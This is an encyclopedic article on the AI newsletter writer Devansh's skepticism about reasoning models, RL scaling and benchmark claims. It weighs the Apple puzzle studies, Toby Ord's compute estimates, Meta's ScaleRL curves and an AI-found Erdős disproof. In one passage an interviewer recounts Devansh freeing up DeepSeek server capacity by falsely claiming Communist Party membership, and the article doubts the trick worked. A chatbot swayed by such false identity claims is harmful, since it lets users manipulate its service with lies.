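# Devansh's Critiques of LLM Hype, Benchmarks and Reasoning Claims

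## Devansh, the newsletter and its main claims

Devansh is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, engineer and writer in New York who publishes *Artificial Intelligence Made Simple*, a newsletter on Substack. Many of its essays explain new research, while others challenge the AI industry's claims. Devansh disputes that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason. Devansh also doubts that more training will turn them into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Devansh also questions whether test scores and launch announcements support the conclusions companies draw from them.

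### Work and audience

Devansh builds AI systems as well as writing about them. In an early 2025 interview with Karen Smiley for the series "AI, Software, and Wetware", Devansh said this work began around 2017 with a project to detect Parkinson's disease from voices on phone calls. Old handsets and bad networks made the sound noisy, so the team tried to make its training data as messy as real calls. It added its own recordings to a public dataset of voice measurements, then deleted some values and scrambled others. Pitch instability too slight for most listeners to notice was one of the best predictors of the disease.

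The system reached 92 percent accuracy, according to ACCESS Newswire's *Devansh Expands Open AI Research Exploring Mathematical Approaches to More Efficient Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Chocolate Milk Cult, the community Devansh founded around the newsletter. That figure needs the same scrutiny Devansh asks for other people's figures, because the release doesn't give the proportion of healthy voices in the test. If it was 92 percent, a program that always answered "healthy" would have scored the same.

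More recently, Devansh's work has moved towards law. The same release, from June 2026, lists Devansh as Head of AI at IQIDIS, a legal AI startup. Kitcaster's *Devansh*, a media kit for podcast bookings from the same year, describes Devansh as the founder of Irys. Stanford CodeX's *Irys AI* lists the company as a New York maker of software for law firms, founded in 2025. Irys sells "model-agnostic reasoning infrastructure", which is a scaffold of software around a model, such as search, memory and checkers, that can work with any company's LLM.

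So Devansh has a financial interest in one side of the argument. Law firms need a product like this one if LLMs reason badly on their own, but perhaps not if the next model can do the whole job by itself. Readers should know about this interest, though it doesn't make the essays wrong, and building such a product is also a good way to find out where models fail.

The newsletter covers much more than LLMs. In the autumn of 2025, the front page of Devansh's *Artificial Intelligence Made Simple* (2025) had an explanation of Microsoft's atmosphere model Aurora, investigations of child labor in the tech industry and of the business of climate change, and a guide to running LLMs at a tenth of the cost or less. Reletter's directory entry, *Artificial Intelligence Made Simple*, lists 222 issues and two other authors, Sergei Polevikov and Barak Epstein.

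The newsletter marked 300,000 subscribers in December 2025. Three months earlier, Chocolate Milk Cult had claimed more than one million monthly readers in the press release MarketersMedia's *Chocolate Milk Cult Spotlights AI Foresight* (2025). By June 2026 the claim was more than 1.5 million readers, with no period given. These figures can all be true, since people read essays without subscribing and Devansh also publishes on LinkedIn and Medium. They all come from Devansh's side, though, and the subscriber count is the most definite. The number of countries with readers is less definite. The blurb that Reletter reproduces gives the figure as over 180, while the one in Devansh's *Recommended by Devansh* gives it as over 200, which exceeds the number of United Nations members. The June release mentions readers at technology companies, AI labs, investment firms and universities.

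### How LLMs learn and how people test them

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text, or token, which may be a word or part of a word. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for Agents*, a technical primer, the model computes

p_θ(x_t | x_<t) = softmax(f_θ(x_<t))

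where x_<t is the text so far, x_t is the next token and θ stands for the weights. The network f gives every possible token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total.

Suppose the text so far is "The court granted the", and only three words can follow. "Motion" gets a score of 2, "appeal" 1 and "request" 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the real document continues with "request", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, about 2.4. If the next word had been "motion", the penalty would have been about 0.4. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process for trillions of tokens. Knowing some law makes it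 easier to predict the words of a judgment, so the weights end up holding a good deal of information about the world as well as about grammar.

After this stage, a network continues documents, which is different from answering questions. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well. The score may come from people's ratings or from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

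Bergmann, in *What is a reasoning model?*, an explainer for IBM, defines a reasoning model as an LLM with extra training to break a complex problem into smaller steps before it gives a final answer. The written steps are called its chain of thought. They help because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so it can build on a half-finished calculation. To encourage these steps with RL, developers have the model attempt a mathematics problem many times, use a program to check the final answers, and adjust the weights so that the chains that ended in correct answers become more likely. Much of the argument over whether these models reason starts from the fact that, in the simplest version, the program checks only the answer, so a chain that reaches the right number through mistakes earns the same reward as a sound proof.

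Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. If the questions leak into a model's training data, which is called contamination, its score can rise even if its ability doesn't. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the kind of problems on a 500-question test. If it memorized the answers to 100 of the questions during training, it gets those 100 right plus 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68 percent. Models also outgrow benchmarks quickly, often matching or exceeding human scores, and *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) points out that nobody generally knows how much of this comes from improved ability and how much from contamination.

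### The three claims

Devansh holds that reasoning models are a dead end and that scaling reinforcement learning (RL), which means training with ever more computing power and data, will not lead to AGI. Devansh also insists that benchmark scores and launch claims need checking before anyone relies on them.

Some of these claims are bolder than others. Hardly anybody objects to checking in principle, so that claim is best judged by particular cases and by the quality of Devansh's own checks. The claims about reasoning models and RL are forecasts of what a technology cannot become, and any new model could prove them wrong. Devansh's alternative, described in the June 2026 release, is research into better architectures, memory and ways of representing knowledge, with the aim that intelligence might be "engineered for accessibility, not just scale."

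The opposing view is that training models to reason has plainly worked. At the start of 2025, models worked step by step only if the user asked them to. By the time the teaching company DeepLearning.AI published the article *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, most new LLMs did so by default and performed better across a wide range of tasks. People who hold this view tend to judge the field by how fast its errors disappear and see little point in listing the ones that remain.

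### Against hype, in favor of useful tools

Devansh criticizes LLM hype but is not opposed to AI. The newsletter has published guides to paid AI tools and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Devansh told Karen about using ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude while working through a paper, for example to ask why a formula contains a square root or to test a guess about what the square root does. Devansh also defends the models against the charge that they are plagiarism machines that merely spit out their training data, which Devansh considers mathematically false and easy to disprove. This is a little overstated, since models do reproduce some passages they have memorized.

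Devansh objects to the use of fear to sell products during the hype cycle. People hear that they are falling behind and must buy something to keep up. Devansh says commentators make this worse when they run a new model once or twice, like the result and publish. Devansh's example was Google's Gemini Flash 2, which was breaking benchmark records at the time. Devansh called it very cool but unstable. When the team asked it to rank three or four legal cases, it could give them nearly identical similarity scores because earlier chats had influenced it. Certain inputs also sent it into an endless loop.

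Devansh had also run a small experiment on hiring, in which ChatGPT scored the same résumé out of 100 with only the name and email address changed. Over five rounds, the totals for Devansh's own name and a white person's name differed by 40 to 45 points out of 500. The direction of the difference varied, with Devansh's name doing very well in some rounds, and five rounds are too few to measure a bias. But they are enough to support Devansh's narrower point that an employer who asks once cannot tell whether the score was fair. Devansh suggested removing personal details and repeating each evaluation five to fifteen times.

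In the same interview, Devansh's working theory is that LLMs do 60 to 80 percent of many jobs very well, while the rest, where precision matters, remains hard. If a model gets one character wrong in a 100-character chemical code, it is 99 percent accurate but has named a different drug. For that reason, the IQIDIS system takes its legal citations from a verified database instead of letting the model write them. Devansh claimed zero error for it, but that is a vendor's claim. Retrieval is more reliable at preventing invented cases than at preventing citations of real cases that don't support the point, which may be why the system also prompts lawyers to double-check the source.

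Using a model can still make economic sense when a person checks its work. In Devansh's illustration, a task that used to take an hour takes five minutes for the model to draft and fifteen for a lawyer to verify. Checking used to take ten minutes, so it now takes longer, but the whole job takes a third of the time. Devansh called it "incredibly stupid," however, to replace an entire team of developers with a bot.

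Devansh was harsher a few months later in MLOps Community's *Behavior Modeling, Secondary AI Effects, Bias Reduction & Synthetic Data* (2025), an interview for a network of engineers who run machine learning systems. Devansh called autonomous agents, which are LLMs that choose their own steps towards a goal, largely a sham, and said Silicon Valley liked them because a company that promises something futuristic can always put off delivering it. Every business Devansh had spoken to had ended up with a more deterministic system, in which an LLM did a limited job at some steps of a fixed sequence. This assessment dates from May 2025 and draws on one consultant's contacts. It has not held up as a general verdict, because agents now carry out long pieces of software work on their own, including Claude Code, the subject of one of Devansh's guides.

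The warning that went with it, which Devansh calls the doorman fallacy, has held up better. A hotel installs automatic doors and dismisses its doorman, assuming his job was to open them. It then discovers that he had also been carrying suitcases, hailing taxis and keeping people who weren't guests out of the lobby, and its customers are less happy. Devansh treats this as a case study but names no hotel, so it is better read as a parable. It does show that a benchmark for door-opening would miss the doorman's other work.

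### Reception

Demetrios Brinkmann, who interviewed Devansh for MLOps Community, introduced the writing as level-headed, with "no hype and no misguided intentions in my eyes." The newsletter's dozen reader testimonials on Shoutout, a site that gathers them, go further. Aris Xenofontos, a partner at the investment firm Seaya Ventures, called Devansh "the best AI author by far," and Andrew Gillies, who works in equity research, valued Devansh as a translator between the industry and its investors. Newsletters collect testimonials to display them, so this praise is selected. The readers praise clarity, depth and good memes, but none of them mentions having checked an argument and found it correct. Another newsletter writer, Abe, calls Devansh passionate and generous in *Recommended by Abe*, and discloses that they are friends.

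Readers' complaints are mild and mostly about form. One admirer on Shoutout admits that the writing "sometimes goes over my head." Brinkmann's one criticism was that Devansh publishes too little and too irregularly. Devansh replied that once or twice a week was already a lot for most people. The essays are also long, and Brinkmann estimated that each takes at least ten minutes to read and another twenty to absorb. Devansh said that AI models, especially Claude, keep recommending cuts to digressions, such as the remarks about jiu-jitsu, because they are unsuitable for professional readers. Devansh keeps them in, and says one led to a joint project with a reader.

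A more serious objection is that Devansh, at least in conversation, often argues from experiences that an outsider cannot test. Brinkmann opened the interview with a story about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It had been showing Devansh server timeout messages, so Devansh claimed to be a member of the Chinese Communist Party working for the glory of China, and server space became available. Brinkmann added that other people had confirmed the trick. But a busy server also frees up by itself, and neither Brinkmann nor Devansh mentioned trying the same request again without the claim.

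## Do reasoning models reason?

Devansh's most sweeping claim is the title of a January 2026 essay, *Reasoning Models Are a Dead End*. Devansh argues that these models compress and do not search, and that the future of reasoning lies in the system around the weights. A month earlier, Devansh had offered an alternative in *How to Teach LLMs to Reason for 50 Cents*. This section covers only the headline claims of the two essays, and it explains compression and search in general terms that may differ from Devansh's own.

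### Compression and search

Suppose somebody asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 391. One person remembers that 17 times 23 is 391. Another tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, none of which divides 391, and then 17, which does. The second person has searched, which means generating candidates, testing each against a rule and throwing out the failures.

The first person used memory, but memory can be more than a list of stored answers. Training compresses trillions of tokens into a limited set of weights, so an LLM mostly keeps what many passages have in common. This can produce good answers to questions nobody has asked in quite that form. The worry is about problems whose solutions don't resemble anything in the training data.

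A chain of thought complicates this picture, because a model can write "try 7, that fails, try 11." If the divisions are correct and each attempt depends on the last, this text functions as a search, and it is hard to say what is missing, even if, as a skeptic would say, the model is imitating written records of other people's searches. It is more useful to ask how long a model can continue such a search on unfamiliar problems before it loses track of where it is.

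An ordinary program can prompt the model for candidates, do the multiplication exactly, record the failures and prompt again without losing its place. Developers can also improve the checker without retraining the model. These advantages make it attractive to put reasoning in the scaffold, and the IQIDIS system uses a similar approach when it takes legal citations from a verified database. But "dead end" is a much stronger claim than "works better with a checker." It implies that further work on the models themselves won't succeed, including more RL, which Devansh disputes in a separate essay.

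### The cheaper alternative

Devansh is therefore promoting a competitor to the approach under attack, and also has a commercial interest in selling scaffolds to law firms. The 50 cents in the title can only cover an addition to an existing model, because any method that starts from an existing LLM inherits weights that cost somebody else far more. The addition teaches reasoning only if it also improves results on problems that weren't used to tune it.

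The June 2026 press release on ACCESS Newswire describes later research into how models navigate uncertainty and "develop structured reasoning pathways." It names no architecture and gives no test results. It mentions an acknowledgment from the Nobel Prize winner Michael Levitt but doesn't quote him. One stated aim is to make intelligence systems more compressible without making them less capable. This seems slightly at odds with an essay that treats compression as a fault in reasoning models, though Devansh may object only to relying on compression alone.

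Other people have produced better evidence that scaffolds help. Imbue (2026), an AI company, built a program that evolves solutions. An LLM proposes changes to a piece of code or text, a scoring function rates the results, and the better ones become the starting point for more changes. On ARC-AGI, a family of visual puzzles whose rules a solver must infer from a few examples, the company found that the system performed far better than the model inside it could alone. *LEVI*, which describes a similar system, reports better scores than rival systems running the most advanced models, at 3.3 to 6.7 times lower cost. Its system achieves this by keeping a more diverse stock of candidate solutions and sending each job to a suitable model.

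These results partly support Devansh's position. They show that adding search around a model can help more than using a bigger model, at least where a program can score the candidates. Imbue's method requires candidates that can be scored approximately, and legal arguments, for example, are hard to score. The results also don't show that the model itself can't reason, since it still has to come up with the candidates.

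### Apple's puzzles

For the other half, the best-known test is a study by six Apple researchers that appeared seven months before Devansh's essay. It isn't clear whether Devansh drew on it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, avoided the usual mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one notch at a time while the rules stayed the same:

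- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides without moving backwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

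Most experiments compared pairs of related models, one trained to reason and one not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini for accuracy. They took 25 samples per model at each difficulty level, allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest. Close to that point, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. More surprisingly, the models failed at about the same point on Tower of Hanoi even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry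 out the steps.

That last result is a concern for anyone who wants reliable reasoning, but it has little to do with search, because a solver that already has the method doesn't need to look for one. The task tests whether a model can follow instructions for hundreds of steps, and failing at that is a different weakness from the one Devansh alleges.

In Apple's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, and typically went wrong after about four moves. The Apple team suspects that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing, so the model had seen less of it in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than the size of the search, much as the compression view predicts. But the study also contains evidence against that view. On moderately hard puzzles, the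 chains of thought went through wrong solutions before reaching right ones, which at least looks like searching.

### Was the test measuring length?

The main objection to the study is that it measured how much a model could write. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The solver must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

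In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, ten disks need around 10,000 tokens, twelve need 41,000, and thirteen need 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. Lawsen also cited a model that stopped partway through a solution and wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

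This objection does not explain why the models collapsed at seven or eight disks, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, roughly 4 percent of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they ran out of room and suggests that they chose to stop early. A model that only stops early should make correct moves until it stops, but in the appendix to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple team answers that the models made illegal moves long before the end. With eight disks the first error came at around move 40, and with ten it came within about the first 100 moves.

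Occasional random errors, which are more likely to occur in longer solutions, don't explain the failures well either. If a model had the same chance of error on every move and made its first error after 40 moves on average, it would get about 97.5 percent of moves right. It would then finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude almost always finished them. Something about the larger puzzle makes each move harder. The Apple researchers also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, which removes the randomness from its output, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness left in, it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles.

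The Apple team points out that programs that solve Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data already, so a model that writes one may only be remembering it. This is a fair reply, but it proves less than it seems to, since human programmers also remember the standard solution and nobody takes that as a sign that they can't reason.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the original study had marked models as failing those puzzles. The Apple team removed those cases and noted that most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

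Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each batch. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They then had two copies of the model take turns with a shared memory, and the pair struggled from four disks on. It often made only legal moves but went back and forth endlessly. Whether a system around the weights helps therefore depends on what the system does, and nothing in this one kept the pair from going in circles.

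On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same researchers found that Gemini could get 100 pairs across in a boat that held four people. This requires no hard decisions, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 99 trips out and 98 back. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work and a solver has to search. The researchers still call such models "stochastic, RL-tuned searchers," and their evidence suggests that the models do search, but badly when few sequences work.

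Other critics cared less about the mechanism. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), all at Pfizer, recast the collapse as an "agentic gap" in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, which is close to Devansh's own remedy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the Apple paper had received too much attention. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that reasoning models were already useful, and even more interesting with tools, whether or not they could solve Tower of Hanoi.

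The title of another study, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also fairly describes Apple's results. But all of this evidence concerns models from 2025, and calling reasoning models a dead end is a claim about the future. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes the opposite view to Devansh on that claim. He recalls that critics of the first reasoning models insisted "they won't generalize" and calls that prediction "resoundingly false."

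### The unit distance proof

The hardest evidence for Devansh to explain came in May 2026, four months after the essay, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface.

A square grid is a good start. A 10-by-10 grid with a spacing of one unit has 180 pairs of points one unit apart, all of them neighbors. If you shrink the grid until five spaces equal one unit, the number rises to 268. Points five spaces apart along a row or column now count, and so do points three spaces apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős used larger grids and better-chosen distances to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs from n points, where c is a constant and c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Most mathematicians believed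 that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model proved that there is a fixed number δ greater than zero such that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which is far removed from drawing dots on paper.

Devansh expects reasoning to come from the system around the weights, so the proof's bearing on his view depends on how much of a system surrounded the model. OpenAI attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), the mathematicians who checked the proof write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot." People then improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI model. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether Lean, a program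 that checks proofs, had verified the results along the way. He answered that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

So the mathematics seems to have come from the model, with no outside program searching for it. Scaffolding was used afterwards to check the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that translated the proof into 14,831 lines that Lean could verify. The translation assumed two older theorems, and the team compared their statements with the original sources by hand. A separate project, Aleph Prover, needed roughly 33,000 lines and assumed the same two theorems.

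Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, relies on Lean, an arrangement much closer to the one Devansh favors. We also can't tell from one proof how often the OpenAI model fails. But even one such proof makes the "dead end" claim very hard to defend, because a reasoning model found a proof that specialists had not found in about 80 years.

### Right answers and the steps behind them

A model's chain of thought is poor evidence that it reasoned its way to a right answer. Quanta Magazine describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. In an earlier study at New York University, rows of dots could replace written steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in open models had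 minimal effect on the answer.

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval," which is between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps are like muttering to jog your memory, and it may not matter much what you mutter as long as it brings up something useful. Of the researchers quoted here, Kambhampati comes closest to Devansh's claim about compression. His hypothesis also explains why models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can use a checker to decide which outputs to reward. Kambhampati thinks the Apple team found how far models can follow steps in this way before they fail, and that newer models can go further without necessarily having learned the underlying method.

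Bubeck, who works for the company that makes the GPT models, calls the Apple results wrong and blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Bubeck says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but also says it would be interesting to run the tests again.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question by reading the model's chain of thought for the unit distance proof. Bubeck told Quanta that the company had released it, but OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary," as Smithsonian Magazine also reports.

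A model can arrive at the number 17 by luck, or by two mistakes that cancel out, but it can't easily arrive at a long proof that way, because every step has to follow. Whatever went on inside the model, its output was a valid chain of reasoning that nobody had written before and that people could learn from. Will Sawin of Princeton soon used the same approach to find an even better arrangement of points. Sawin and a mathematician named Bloom, with their colleagues, used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

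The model may still have relied partly on retrieval. The proof uses known theorems, and perhaps the model's great advantage was having so many of them stored in its weights. But mathematicians also apply old tools to new problems. If compression can do this, Devansh may be right that the models compress but wrong about what follows from it.

How a model reaches its answer matters more when nobody can check the answer thoroughly. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that people want "the right answer for the right reason," so that they can trust the system on the next problem. A lawyer who asks a model to interpret an unusual contract has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and here Devansh's case for outside checks is much stronger than the case against the models.

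### A defender of LLM reasoning who recommends Devansh

*Beyond Formalism*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Interesting Engineering, defends LLM reasoning against the computer scientist Jingde Cheng, who holds that LLMs can never reason correctly, even in principle. Cheng argues that in correct reasoning, the premises must give conclusive and relevant evidence for the conclusion, and that a system that predicts likely words can't guarantee this, however good its answers look.

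The essay's author replies that Cheng has defined reasoning too narrowly. The author sees reasoning as a spectrum that includes analogy, guesswork and combining distant ideas, and thinks LLMs are good at these. This is a reasonable point about the word, but the author offers no experiments to show how well LLMs do any of these things. The author also relies heavily on hybrid systems that combine LLMs with symbolic logic, retrieval and planning. This greatly weakens the defense of LLMs on their own, and it brings the author quite close to Devansh's view of where reasoning should happen.

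In a note dated 29 August 2025, the author gave a "must-read" recommendation to Devansh's article on how Google and Stanford made AI more interpretable with a 20-year-old technique. According to the author, the article explains that a model stores many concepts in overlapping patterns of numbers, and that two quite different methods for separating them reach the same limit. The suggested reason is that only so many nearly independent directions fit into a given space. The note came more than four months before *Reasoning Models Are a Dead End*, so it isn't an assessment of that essay. But the author still believed that models reason after reading Devansh on how they store what they know and declaring that "Devansh is right."

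## Can more reinforcement learning produce general intelligence?

Devansh published *Scaling Reinforcement Learning will never lead to AGI* in December 2025, a month before calling reasoning models a dead end. It criticizes reinforcement learning (RL), the training method behind those models. Devansh expects that more RL will not produce emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear without anybody training for them directly.

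Devansh had made an earlier forecast about AGI in December 2024, when the subtitle of *6 AI Trends that will Define 2025* included the words "spoiler- this list does not contain AGI." That forecast was right, but it covered only one year, so it was unlikely to be wrong. The title of a later piece, *How AI will Change in 2026*, contains no forecast that can be checked. "Never" is a much bolder claim, and the best evidence for it comes from other people's work.

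### How RL changes a model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a method close to the one DeepSeek made popular. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then works out each answer's advantage:

a_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

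where r_i is the reward for answer i and G is the number of answers. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and gets 4 right. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then favors or discourages each answer according to its advantage. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

RL can only strengthen successes the model already reaches by chance, which gives a skeptic a good argument, whether or not it is Devansh's own. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has about a 1.6 percent chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the first success takes about 62,500 batches on average.

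But making rare behavior common can look like creating a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time. It completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 90 percent per step, it completes the proof 35 percent of the time, even though nobody trained it on that proof. Khatri and colleagues also cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which a small model learned solution strategies through long RL training that the original model didn't have. A reasoning model has since disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which makes it even harder to defend the claim that RL can never produce new abilities.

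### What "never" rules out

"Will never lead to AGI" could mean that RL isn't enough by itself, and many researchers would agree with that. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers several of them, including Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever. One approach it describes would make RL part of a larger system, in which the AI has a world model to predict how an action changes the world and still uses RL to learn what to do.

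Taken literally, "never lead to" is a stronger claim. It would be false if RL produced models good enough at research to find whatever is missing. "Never" also covers every future training recipe, starting model and budget, so evidence that one method is getting expensive can't establish the claim.

In June 2025 Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, took the opposite and equally sweeping view. They credited RL with the progress of reasoning models and suggested that it might be the last new approach needed before AGI.

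### Ten thousand times more computing power

Companies turned to RL after the previous kind of scaling slowed. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, OpenAI increased pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it.

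The strongest support for Devansh comes from a later paper, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares two ways of using computing power, or compute, on a reasoning model. A company can do more RL during training or use more compute for inference, which is the work the model does each time it answers. More inference here mostly means a longer chain of thought.

The data came from OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, which showed its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent, but with 100 times more RL compute it rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. In both cases, each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by a roughly constant amount. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference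 compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

The rule is approximate. Based on the o1 figures alone, going from 20 to 80 percent would take around 4,300 times more RL. A later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of o1 and its successor o3, fits the rule better. It shows the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent with a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

RL scales poorly partly because it gives the model little to learn from. A model may write thousands of tokens and then receive feedback only on whether the answer was right, whereas in pre-training it is corrected on every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of compute.

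None of this mattered much at first, because companies were using so little RL. By Ord's rule, each tenfold increase is worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. The bill for each increase, however, depends on how large RL already is compared with pre-training:

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase from the row above |
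|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

The next row is worth paying for only if people use the model enough. Suppose pre-training costs $1 billion. Raising spending on reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 percent of that costs another $90 million. If the improved model needs only a third as many tokens to do equally well, it saves two-thirds of the cost of answering questions, so the company recovers the $90 million once it has answered questions that would have cost $135 million with the old model. With the same saving, going from 100 to 1,000 percent costs $9 billion and breaks even at $13.5 billion, which a sufficiently popular model could still justify.

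Ord also estimates that RL would have to grow a million-fold to match one jump between GPT generations. For xAI's Grok 4, which used 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing each chip with five data centers as large as the original, then using five years of the world's electricity. This estimate is much less reliable than the AIME comparison because it combines Ord's exchange rate with earlier estimates of how inference compares with pre-training, one of them from a study of board games.

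Ord also had RL training curves from only one company and one benchmark. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, but Ord infers that figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Ord largely agrees with Devansh on cost, and expected only another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. They differ on emergent capabilities, since Ord credits RL with a record of finding solutions beyond its training data and surpassing human level. Companies could also avoid the million-fold cost by finding a better method, and they have strong reasons to look for one.

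### Ceilings that move

The study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, is useful here because it tests what a better method can do. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They described each training run with a curve:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_C is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of compute C, R_0 is its starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a run has made 90 percent of its gain by three times C_mid and 99 percent by ten times. Another tenfold increase can add no more than the remaining 1 percent.

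In most of the experiments, the team trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems from a set of about 53,000. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times at every check. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run, then kept training to see whether it predicted the later results. With their best recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

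This supports the narrower version of Devansh's claim. For a given model, recipe and set of problems, RL eventually stops improving performance, and researchers can estimate early on the level at which it will plateau. In slides for ICLR 2026, Khatri and colleagues warn that you "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!"

The same experiments also show how to raise the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the final token probabilities with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Giving the model room for about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final performance. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model while using a sixth of the RL compute. So the compute needed for an improvement through RL depends heavily on the starting model, and Ord's exchange rate may not hold for a different one.

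The gains from individual tricks aren't additive. When the team removed parts of ScaleRL one at a time, the performance ceiling hardly changed, and most of the losses were in efficiency. The curve also had to flatten eventually, because no model can solve more than 100 percent of the problems. A model whose score has flattened on one set of problems may still learn from harder ones.

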